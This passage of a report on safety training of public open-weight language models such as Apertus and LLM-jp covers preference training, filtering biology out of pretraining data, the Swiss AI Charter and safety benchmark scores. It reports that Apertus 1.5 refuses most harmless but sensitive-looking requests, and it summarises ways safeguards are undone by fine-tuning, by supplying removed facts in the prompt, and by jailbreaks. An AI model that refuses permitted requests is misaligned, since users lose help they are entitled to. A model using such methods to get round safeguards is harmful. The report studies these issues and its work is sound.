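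The second step, direct preference optimisation, needs pairs of better and worse answers. The team took safety questions from an extended version of AnswerCarefully and had the model write four answers to each. Another model, again gpt-oss-120b, graded their safety from 1 to 5. The team paired the best answer with the worst if the best scored above 3 and the two were at least a point apart. It dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the model might otherwise have learned to prefer a certain length. This left 1,193 safety pairs for the smaller model and 1,327 for the larger one, less than 1 percent of all pairs in each case.

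For each pair, training lowers this loss:

L = −log σ(β[(log π(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁺)) − (log π(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this step began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and LLM-jp sets it to 0.5.

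At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so the square bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log probability of a refusal by 1 and lowers that of a harmful answer by 3, the bracket becomes 4, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on how probable the two answers are, so it can fall without the facts in the harmful answer being removed from the weights. This helps explain why further training can reverse the result.

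It's unclear how much the safety data helps. On the 336 test questions, both LLM-jp-4 models score slightly higher than gpt-oss-20b, a similar-sized model from OpenAI. But the models come from different developers and differ in more than their safety data, so the comparison can't isolate that data's effect. The test questions also come from the same dataset as the training questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle other kinds of requests.

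Ai2's OLMo models are fully open, so outsiders can inspect their post-training data, including the examples that teach the models to refuse. LLM-jp and the Apertus team also publish their preference pairs. A smaller public project could reuse this material instead of writing its own, if the licences allow it.

Some public developers release models with no safety training at all. Tilde warns in its model card, *TildeOpen-30b*, that the model is "not yet adapted to follow instructions or aligned with safety features", and OpenEuroLLM gives a similar warning about Prelude 9B. Such releases make sense because refusals are of little use to a developer who is about to retrain the model, as Tilde plans to do to build a translation system. The marginal risk, meaning the harm a release enables beyond what existing models and tools already allow, is probably small, since people can already download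 other base models, including those of Apertus. The main danger is that a deployer overlooks the warning and puts the base model straight into a product.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested what happens when a model never learns the dangerous material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how much biology text the team had removed from the training data.

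The team used the biology part of WMDP as a harmless stand-in for actual bioweapons information. Its multiple-choice questions cover related subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms from a blocklist, which the team compiled by running Llama 3.3 over 24,453 biology documents. About 8 percent of the pretraining documents contained enough of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier can then separate the dangerous documents from harmless ones, such as an article on hospital hygiene. The team removed every flagged document from the first 500 billion tokens. It used the classifier for only one of its two main filtered models, and only in the last 50 billion tokens.

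Models can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, which makes the result harder to measure. On this test, picking the longest option gets 46 percent correct, compared with 25 percent by chance. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. It also used a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

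The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version, but they matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

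Filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous facts, but the model can still use them if someone puts them in the prompt, a weakness that refusals don't share. The team wrote 1,000 questions and included the relevant passage with each one, and the filtered models answered well. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. The best defence against this was circuit breaking, training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore work well together, but no combination held up when attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

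The resistance to fine-tuning also has limits. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is cheap, and anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. They don't know how much of that material an attacker would need.

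The models handled only text, weren't trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. The results support filtering as one layer of protection, but they don't show that a filtered model is safe.

### Why toxicity filters work differently

The results for toxic language are much less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that filtered harmful and toxic text from pretraining data and then added safety training. Some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered text. The two groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

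O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. A model needs no precise information to be rude or to try to help with a crime, and it can pick up these tendencies from all kinds of text. A technical fact about a virus appears in few documents, so removing them can keep the model from learning it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. It suggests that the Apertus toxicity filter does little to make the model's safety training last, though it may reduce offensive output.

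Filtering does at least seem to require little computing. The classifier used 0.83 percent of the computing that went into training the model. The amount it needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so for a model as large as the bigger Apertus the share would be about a tenth of that. Covering many languages is likely to take more effort, since a blocklist of English terms would miss a paper in Russian or Chinese. A filtered model would also be less helpful to people who study viruses for good reasons.

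If a fully open project publishes both its original collection and its filtered one, anyone can compare the two and extract the documents that the developers considered dangerous. The project would have to keep some data private or accept this risk. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the text they had removed.

Commercial labs have gone further with filtering but disclose less about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most frontier labs use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues found that several labs mention filtering publicly, but none explains precisely what it removed or how well the removal worked.

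### Later work

Researchers have more recently tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest, and a mostly harmless document can still contain dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens. *Deep Ignorance* also tests whether training models on deliberately false biology can go beyond what filtering achieves. This training brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

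*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a more successful addition. Both authors work at EPFL, and Jaggi is one of the leaders of Apertus. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights. They first removed the most medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, which together made up 20 percent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step on some of the removed text that changed the weights to raise the loss instead of lowering it, which made the correct next token less probable.

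The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it could predict such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how much text this took for the largest models.

| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out medical documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| The same, plus unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
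| Filtering out medical tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering out documents, plus suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to a factor of 20 in the largest. The side effects were fairly small. Performance on general text hardly changed, but the models lost somewhat more of their knowledge of biology, the subject closest to the suppressed material that was meant to be kept, than with filtering alone.

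Two million tokens is still very little, about one ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. The figure isn't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different models and subjects and measured different things. A model may get better at predicting medical articles just by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer difficult questions about them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

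The Swiss team can't easily apply either method to the current Apertus models, because version 1.5 continues from the weights of version 1, which was trained on text that nobody had filtered for hazards. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models from scratch, and Glarou and Jaggi removed the medical documents before training began. Neither study tests whether filtering or suppression would help with a model that already has the knowledge. To apply these results directly, the team would have to train a new model from scratch, and pretraining the larger version 1 model alone took about 6 million GPU hours.

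## Whose values are these models trained to follow?

These models are trained mostly to follow their developers' values, and Apertus is the best-documented example. Its Swiss researchers wrote a set of principles, the Swiss AI Charter, and asked a small group of residents whether they agreed with it. The researchers then used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to judge which answers followed the principles.

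### The Swiss AI Charter

Preference training needs a standard for which answers are better. Most people can agree on one for a maths problem, but not for whether parents may take their children out of certain lessons. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite research showing that people in different countries want different things from a chatbot, and note that ready-made preference data generally doesn't reflect these differences. They therefore based a charter on values they see in Switzerland's constitution and political traditions, including neutrality, consensus, federalism and respect for cultural diversity.

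Version 1.0, from August 2025, is just over two pages long. Its 11 articles contain 68 numbered clauses.

| Article | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | Be helpful, harmless and honest, and put factual correctness above style |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning standards | Cite evidence, separate fact from opinion, and admit when the answer is unknown |
| 3. Respectful communication | Favour no culture over another, avoid taking sides too soon, and look for compromises |
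| 4. Preventing harm | Refuse requests involving violence or illegal activity, and direct people at risk of self-harm to professional help |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | Name the conflict openly, explain the trade-off, and avoid irreversible steps |
| 6. Professional competence boundaries | Explain medicine, law and finance without giving licensed advice |
| 7. Collective decision-making | Favour consensus, local solutions and gradual change |
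| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | Respect people's own judgment and collect little personal data |
| 9. Long-term orientation and sustainability | Consider later generations, and reject solutions that only move a problem elsewhere |
| 10. Human agency | Leave final control to humans, and seek neither power nor self-preservation |
| 11. AI identity and limits | Tell users that it is an AI, and claim no emotions or consciousness |

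Most of the text could come from any country. The Swiss character is clearest in Article 7, under which the model should favour decentralised solutions (clause 7.5) and prefer steady steps to abrupt or radical shifts (7.6). Many people hold these views, but they are political positions, and someone who wants to nationalise the railways next year has reason to object to them.

The charter also doesn't rank its articles. Clause 1.2 always puts accuracy, completeness and usefulness first, while clause 4.2 always puts human safety above abstract considerations. Article 5 gives some guidance on conflicts, such as avoiding established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, but it leaves much of the weighing to whoever applies the charter, and in training another language model did that.

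### Which questions fall under the charter

The team used the charter to score answers only on controversial topics. It took most of its prompts from the preference data for Ai2's OLMo 2 and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rate how much a person's ideology would change the answer, from 0 to 3. The instructions give the capital of France as an example of a 0, student mental health policy as a 2, and parents' right to opt out of lessons as a 3. The team then sorted the rated prompts into two groups, controversial and ordinary, and added prompts from two other datasets to the controversial group. This gave 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones, so the charter judge covered about 16 percent of the prompts.

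To check the sorting, volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL provided 800 labels. Qwen3-32B matched them 73 percent of the time with the best of four sets of instructions, while any two volunteers agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time. People from two universities may share blind spots about what is controversial. Some prompts in the controversial group, such as a request to flood online forums with misleading health claims about vaccines, don't really involve disputes about values.

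For the ordinary prompts, the team used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score the quality of each answer. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 26 million preference pairs. The team argues that standards such as correctness and helpfulness are uncontroversial for most topics. This is probably true for algebra, but when the classifier misses a political question, the reward model scores the answer based on the preferences in those pairs, without reference to the charter.

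### The judge

For each controversial prompt, the team collected answers from Apertus and from several Llama and Qwen models. It told the Llama and Qwen models to answer using personas from a large public collection and one persona based on the charter. This gave the judge a range of views to compare.

The judge was again Qwen3-32B. It received the full charter, the question and one answer, with an instruction to return only a number from 1 to 9. The team averaged all nine numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of taking the most likely one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to 7, 0.3 to 6 and 0.1 to 8, the score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

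The team tested the judge on answers that Qwen3-32B had deliberately made worse, one step at a time, with changes such as wrong dates, missing parts, typing errors and contradictory arguments. A judge that ranks these answers correctly can recognise bad writing and reasoning, but that is little evidence that it can tell a neutral answer from a partisan one.

Schlag (2026) complained in an April talk, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, that existing models are "aligned to foreign interests". Yet Apertus was trained to handle controversial topics using scores from Qwen3-32B, a Chinese company's model, and ordinary topics using a reward model built on an American company's model. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Qwen3-32B may have learned to treat some subjects accordingly. The charter in the prompt should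 pull its scores towards Swiss principles, but on a question about Taiwan, Qwen's training still affects which answer it scores as neutral.

In a later version of the talk, from May, Schlag says that "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models" now judges the answers, and that Apertus learns its behaviour without direct human feedback. Using several judges should reduce the effect of any one model's bias, unless the others share it.

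### How QRPO turns scores into training

The scores feed into a training method called QRPO (*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, 2025). QRPO replaces each score with its percentile among the answers the model already writes for the same prompt, because a 6.8 may be excellent for a hard question and mediocre for an easy one.

Before this training stage, the team had Apertus write ten reference answers to every prompt. Suppose their scores for the question about parents are 4.1, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2, 5.5, 5.9, 6.3, 7.0, 7.4 and 8.1. An answer with a score of 6.8 beats seven of the ten, so its percentile reward R is 0.7. Training then lowers this loss:

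L = [R − b log Z − b log(π(y)/π₀(y))]²

As in LLM-jp's preference training, π(y) and π₀(y) are the current and starting probabilities of the answer y, and b corresponds to β. The team sets b to 5 divided by the length of the answer in tokens, or about 0.03 on average. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however harsh the judge is, so Z always equals b(e^(1/b) − 1).

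The loss is zero when π(y)/π₀(y) = e^(R/b)/Z. With b at 0.03, b log Z is about 0.895, and an answer has to score above that to become more probable:

| Reference answers beaten | R | Target probability of the whole answer | Average change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 33 times higher | +2 percent |
| 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 times higher | +0.1 percent |
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 660 times lower | −4 percent |

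An above-average answer can become less probable because the probabilities have to add up to 1, and with such a small b the method moves most of the probability to the best tenth of answers. For the ordinary prompts, though, the team trained only on the extremes, picking one answer that scored higher than all ten reference answers and one from around the bottom fifth.

Direct preference optimisation, the method LLM-jp used, uses only which of two answers is better, so it treats a choice between two poor answers much like a choice between two good ones. QRPO accounts for how good each answer is compared with the model's usual output. In the team's experiments, the two methods gave similar results for the 8-billion-weight model, but QRPO did better for the larger one.

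However, a percentile only measures an answer relative to the reference answers. If all ten are partisan, a slightly less partisan answer gets the full reward of 1.0. The charter then improves the model's answers but may not bring them up to its standard.

### Do Swiss residents agree with the charter?

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. The results include only the roughly 88 percent who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article in full and rated how far AI chatbots should follow it, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

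Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding people who were neutral or unsure. With them included, about 91 percent of the answers were in favour. Article 4, on harm, had the firmest support, with 91.3 percent choosing "always". Article 6, on licensed professions, had the lowest agreement, at 92.6 percent.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The agreement rates for the 11 articles average 96.4 percent, not the published 97.3. If 88 percent of 163 people passed the check, about 143 remained, so one person would be 0.7 percent of the sample. But the smallest share in the results is 0.5 percent, which suggests about 185 respondents. Neither problem changes the overall finding of strong approval.

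But it's easy to approve of principles this general, since few people want a chatbot that ignores evidence or causes harm. People who support the same principles can still want opposite answers to a specific question. For example, assisted suicide is legal in Switzerland under certain conditions. If a seriously ill user asks about it, Article 4 points towards a warning and a referral to professional help, while Article 8 points towards respecting the user's decision and avoiding paternalism.

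Survey respondents also had to give a single verdict on each article, however many clauses it had. A respondent who liked the parts of Article 7 about presenting facts neutrally but disliked its preference for gradual change could not record both opinions.

The results support the claim that these residents find the charter's principles acceptable, which is weaker than the team's conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values. There was no comparison group, so people in Brazil or Japan might have agreed just as strongly. In a second task, respondents ranked knowledge and reasoning well ahead of the other articles in importance. Collective decision-making, the most recognisably Swiss article, ranked among the lowest, and only 61 percent said that a chatbot should always follow it. With 143 respondents, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way even if the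 sample were random.

Approval of the charter also doesn't show that the model follows it. Under clause 4.6, answers should avoid harmful stereotypes, but Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems. The team had Qwen3-32B write test questions based on Article 4, but only on that one of the charter's 11 articles.

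### Has the public revised the charter?

When the Swiss AI Initiative published the charter, it planned to let other institutions and communities revise it through a "democratized process". By November 2026 there was no sign that this had happened. In May, Schlag still described the charter as "our current view" of how AI models should behave. The newest posts on the Apertus website in November covered version 1.5, a meeting of developers and the services that host the model.

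In its July announcement, Public AI calls the former Swiss AI Charter the Apertus Charter and mentions no consultation. It also says version 1.5 adheres more strongly to the charter. But only the smaller model went through the final charter-based training stage, and Public AI's main chat service runs the larger one.

In September, the Swiss technology company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo, giving the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). This feedback may help them find bad answers, but it is a poor substitute for the promised revision because users who rate an answer don't get a say in the principles behind it. EPFL's AI Center has a Citizens' Assembly on AI, which could be a suitable place to discuss the charter.

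### How other developers set out their values

LLM-jp relies more on examples, mainly the AnswerCarefully questions and the answer pairs graded for safety. Examples are more precise than principles because they show exactly what the model should answer, but they are harder to debate because a critic has to work out the underlying rule from hundreds of cases. Apertus has little material like this. Of the about 4 million examples in its first round of fine-tuning, only 226 were questions and answers based on the charter.

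A country that builds on Apertus, as AI Singapore did for one version of SEA-LION, can replace the Swiss values. The charter affects only post-training, so a team can avoid it entirely by starting from the base model, then add its own principles. If the team starts from the finished assistant instead, it inherits at least some of the Swiss preferences.

Commercial labs write charters too, and the Apertus team borrowed its approach, Constitutional AI, from Anthropic. Anthropic's own constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why. The Swiss charter gives few reasons, which may be a weakness. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. The study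 didn't cover Apertus, but it is a reason to doubt that good scores on 72,698 prompts will carry over to every other situation.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Article 10 of the Swiss charter addresses similar issues but has no such ranking. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

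Some companies with closed models also state their principles. Swiss AI differs by combining what it advertises as "open values" with open weights and open data, so outsiders can read the charter, examine the preference data and retrain the model without clause 7.6. Users of a closed model can only read the company's document and try to check whether the model's behaviour matches it.

### Could a state-funded model carry a government's line?

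A government that pays for a model could want it to defend official policy, and users may trust a university's chatbot more than a ministry's press office. The Swiss project has an openly political aim. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, told USI that the developers wanted the model's answers to be in line with the principles of Swiss democracy and checked whether they were.

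These principles also reach users through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. LM Studio's *apertus v1.5*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers, includes a system prompt that summarises the charter. Its "Swiss context" section tells the model to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles and to align with Swiss constitutional values. Users outside Switzerland get these instructions too if they keep the default settings, although anyone running the model can delete them.

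Constitutional values differ from the current government's policies, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Clause 4.7 calls for "principled neutrality", and Swiss politicians disagree about what neutrality requires, for example on sanctions. An answer that treats the government's interpretation as the obvious one would favour the government's position without anyone having ordered it.

There is no public evidence that Swiss officials have influenced the charter or the model's answers. The researchers describe the charter as their own work, and the biases that Ibrahim reports resemble those of commercial models, which suggests that they come from shared sources such as web text. The Chinese rules are much clearer evidence of a state shaping what models say, and they apply to private companies. South Korea's science ministry has a different kind of leverage because it decides which teams stay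 in the national competition and keep their chips. It could use this leverage to ask for particular answers, but this has not been shown.

Supporters of public AI think it is more dangerous to leave these decisions to companies. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) argues that a public alternative to corporate AI is essential for the technology to benefit democracy. Schlag warns that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". This applies to the Swiss team too, but its principles are public and numbered, so a critic can object to a specific clause. A ministry would also find it harder to hide an instruction in a project that publishes its training data and code.

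So far, though, no one has to respond to critics' objections. Regular public revision would partly fix this, as would a test of how the charter changes the model's politics. Outsiders could already run such a test, because the weights from each stage of Apertus 1.5's training are published. They could ask the smaller model the questions from past Swiss referendums before and after the charter stage, and see whether its answers moved towards the government's recommendations.

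## How do public models score on safety tests against commercial ones?

When the Apertus team compared 20 open-weight models in 2025, the public ones gave harmful answers less often on average than the commercial ones. But scores vary so much within each group that knowing who built a model helps little in predicting its score. Newer model versions have also changed the rankings, and most of the tests are in English.

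### What HarmBench measures

HarmBench is a set of harmful requests with a fixed method for scoring the answers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list eight kinds of request: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cybercrime, harassment, misinformation, copyright violations, illegal acts and general harm. A classifier labels each answer by whether the model complied with the request. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the model complied, so lower is better.

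The team used direct requests, which openly ask for something harmful, and human-written jailbreaks, which it considers the most basic kind of jailbreak. The published numbers fit an overall score in which jailbreaks count five times as much as direct requests. For the larger Apertus, this gives (10.3 + 5 × 36.2) / 6 = 31.9. Apertus's developers leave jailbreak resistance to whoever hosts the model, so most of its score measures something they didn't try to achieve.

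### The 2025 scores

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for 19 of the 20 models, in the versions available in 2025. "Public" here includes universities and nonprofits.

| Model | Developer | Group | Overall | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | Marin, a project led from Stanford | public | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| EuroLLM-9B | EuroLLM | public | 6.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
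| ALLaM-7B | Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority | public | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B (preview) | EuroLLM | public | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | commercial | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Ai2 | public | 10.7 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | commercial | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| Salamandra-7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | public | 14.5 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | commercial | 16.2 | 10.3 | 17.4 |
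| OLMo-2-32B | Ai2 | public | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| K2-Chat | LLM360, a research group | public | 24.1 | 15.3 | 25.9 |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss AI | public | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Minerva-7B | Sapienza University of Rome | public | 33.9 | 23.8 | 35.9 |
| Apertus-8B | Swiss AI | public | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | commercial | 38.1 | 18.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | commercial | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |
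| Gemma-3-12B | Google | commercial | 42.2 | 25.0 | 45.7 |
| Teuken-7B | OpenGPT-X, a German consortium | public | 45.3 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | commercial | 49.4 | 29.1 | 53.5 |

The 12 public models average 20.4 and the seven commercial ones average 29.6. The table and these averages leave out SmolLM3, a small, fully open model from the company Hugging Face, which had the worst score at 51.1. Counting it as commercial would raise the commercial average to 32.3.

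### Why the averages mislead

The commercial average doesn't describe any of the models in it well. Alibaba's three models average 13, while the four from Google and Meta average 42. If the team had tested only Alibaba's models, the public developers would have come out worse. Because the average covers only three companies, the result depends heavily on which ones the team picked.

Weaker models also have an advantage on this test, because the classifier counts a failure only if the model understands a harmful request and can carry it out. Two other tests in the same comparison suggest that this advantage matters. BBQ uses questions that tend to bring out social biases, and ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises subtly toxic statements. The commercial models do better on both, leading by 73.9 to 63.9 on BBQ and by 85.9 to 72.5 on ToxiGen.

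EuroLLM-9B has the second-best HarmBench score in the table but scores only 51.5 on ToxiGen, where guessing would give about 50. Its low rate of harmful answers may come from careful training, limited ability or both, and HarmBench doesn't distinguish between these causes. Limited ability can't explain all the results, because Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most capable models in the table, also has a low rate of harmful answers, while the much smaller Teuken-7B has a high one. Teuken also gave harmful answers to direct requests more often than to jailbreaks, which suggests that there were few refusals for jailbreaks to bypass.

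The overall score also compares models whose developers had different aims. Apertus-70B does better than Llama-3.3-70B and slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B on direct requests alone, and falls behind Qwen only on jailbreaks. The result on direct requests would matter more to someone choosing a model for a translation office than to someone running a public chatbot, who would care more about jailbreaks.

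HarmBench's prompts are in English, although developers built several of these models mainly for other languages. Refusals in English are weak evidence of how a model will behave in Arabic or Italian. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, also uses English prompts and warns that guardrails often depend on the language.

Finally, the developers of one of the models ran all the tests. Even an honest team has to choose settings and a classifier, and these choices affect the scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) argues that such choices can make it hard to tell whether different scores reflect different models or only different evaluations. For example, the Apertus team gave the first 8-billion-weight Apertus a ToxiGen score of 80.2 in 2025, but its 2026 report gives the same model 70.4. The larger model's score fell from 70.3 to 62.5. These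 differences are bigger than many of the gaps between different developers' models.

### Apertus 1.5 refuses more, but not only harmful requests

The 2025 scores apply only to the versions tested, and the Apertus team has since published newer results. EPFL compares version 1.5 with its predecessors and three outside models. "Toxic text" is the share of toxic output on PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual test, and WMDP measures hazardous knowledge.

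| Model | HarmBench (lower is better) | BBQ (higher is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) | Toxic text (lower is better) | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1, 8B | 35.2 | 65.2 | 70.4 | 4.7 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 26.5 | 67.6 | 81.8 | 7.9 | 53.5 |
| Apertus 1, 70B | 31.9 | 68.6 | 62.5 | 3.7 | 54.9 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | 29.1 | 80.5 | 86.8 | 7.0 | 56.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21.0 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 7.0 | 49.8 |
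| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 3.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 72.0 | 87.3 | 6.3 | 57.1 |

On HarmBench, the smaller Apertus model improved more than the larger one. It now complies with 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests, down from 16.2 percent, but jailbreaks still succeed in 31.5 percent of attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, a commercial model of about the same size, does far better, with an overall failure rate of 1.6 percent.

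The smaller gain on HarmBench is more convincing than the gains on BBQ and ToxiGen, because EPFL used those two tests to guide its alignment work and kept HarmBench out of it. The size of the ToxiGen gain also depends on which of the predecessor's scores is used for comparison. The smaller model scored 11.4 points above its predecessor's 2026 score, but only 1.6 points above the 2025 score.

Version 1.5 did worse than version 1 on two safety measures. It produces toxic text more often at both sizes, though the rates are still close to those of OLMo 3 and Llama 3.3. Both models also answer slightly more of the WMDP questions correctly, which EPFL expected because they are more capable overall. The larger Apertus now does about as well on these questions as Llama 3.3 70B, so its developers can't assume it will answer questions on hazardous subjects less accurately than a commercial model of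 that size.

The new version also refuses far more harmless requests. EPFL measured this with the hard part of OR-Bench, a collection of requests that look harmful but mostly aren't. The smaller model refused 3.6 percent of them after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5 percent after all the alignment stages. For the larger model, the rate rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Most of the increase came from direct preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning produced little refusal, with only about 16,000 safety examples out of 3.7 million.

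EPFL points out that some of these requests do deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the exact rates. Even so, the tradeoff looks poor, because someone who uses a known jailbreak still gets a harmful answer from the smaller model nearly a third of the time, while people with legitimate questions on sensitive topics probably get many more refusals. A HarmBench score therefore needs an over-refusal score next to it, since a model that refuses almost everything could otherwise rank first.

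Apertus 1.5 accepts images, which attackers can also use to jailbreak it. On MM-SafetyBench, which tests for such attacks, the public and commercial groups again each had strong and weak models. Among the public models, attacks succeeded 25.1 percent of the time against Ai2's Molmo2-8B, 28.5 percent against the larger Apertus, 38.0 percent against the smaller Apertus, and 52.1 percent against EuroVLM-9B, an image model from the EuroLLM family. Among the commercial models, the rates were 22.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B and 57.9 percent for Mistral's Pixtral 12B.

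The 2025 comparison gave the score of 8.0 to a preview of EuroLLM-22B, before the final model came out. The consortium has since rebuilt its post-training data, and the benchmarks in *EuroLLM-22B* cover instruction following, knowledge, science, coding and translation, but not safety. The preview's good result may therefore not hold for the final model.

### Results in other languages

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran LinguaSafe, a safety test in 12 languages, on the first Apertus. They weighted harmful answers by severity, and lower scores are better. The table shows scores averaged over all 12 languages.

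| Type of harm | Apertus-70B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes and illegal acts | 40.1 | 45.1 |
| Harm and misuse | 41.7 | 43.2 |
| Explicit content | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Privacy and property | 52.8 | 55.9 |
| Fairness and justice | 55.3 | 60.7 |

The differences between languages are small. Averaged over the five types of harm, the larger model scores between 46.6 in Bengali and 48.9 in Thai, with English at 48.8. The smaller one scores between 49.4 in Chinese and 53.1 in Hungarian and Serbian. The larger model does slightly worse in English than in ten of the other 11 languages, even though translation can get around refusals. Its refusals may carry over well between languages, or it may rarely refuse in any language.

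The overall scores are not good. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention scores of 21 to 45 for other open-weight models, although the test's creators calculated those differently. They also list LinguaSafe among the evaluation tools in which they found problems. LinguaSafe is poorly suited to a Swiss model because none of its 12 languages is a national language of Switzerland.

*Schützen* (2026) at least covers German, along with Bulgarian. Its researchers, some of them at INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute behind BgGPT, wrote 3,978 prompts per language and adapted the names, events and laws to each country. They tested 15 models, 12 in each language. These are the percentages of safe answers for some of them:

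| Model | Group | German | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | commercial, closed | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BgGPT-27B | public | – | 99.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | commercial, open-weight | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | public | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o | commercial, closed | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| LLäMmlein-7B | public (German university) | 84.6 | – |

Two public models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o. EuroLLM-9B gave no unsafe answers to questions about specifically German issues, such as political controversies and historical events, but about 1 percent of its answers to the Bulgarian equivalents were unsafe. A quarter of the prompts were harmless questions containing alarming words, and most of the rest were direct requests, so the test is much easier than HarmBench's jailbreaks.

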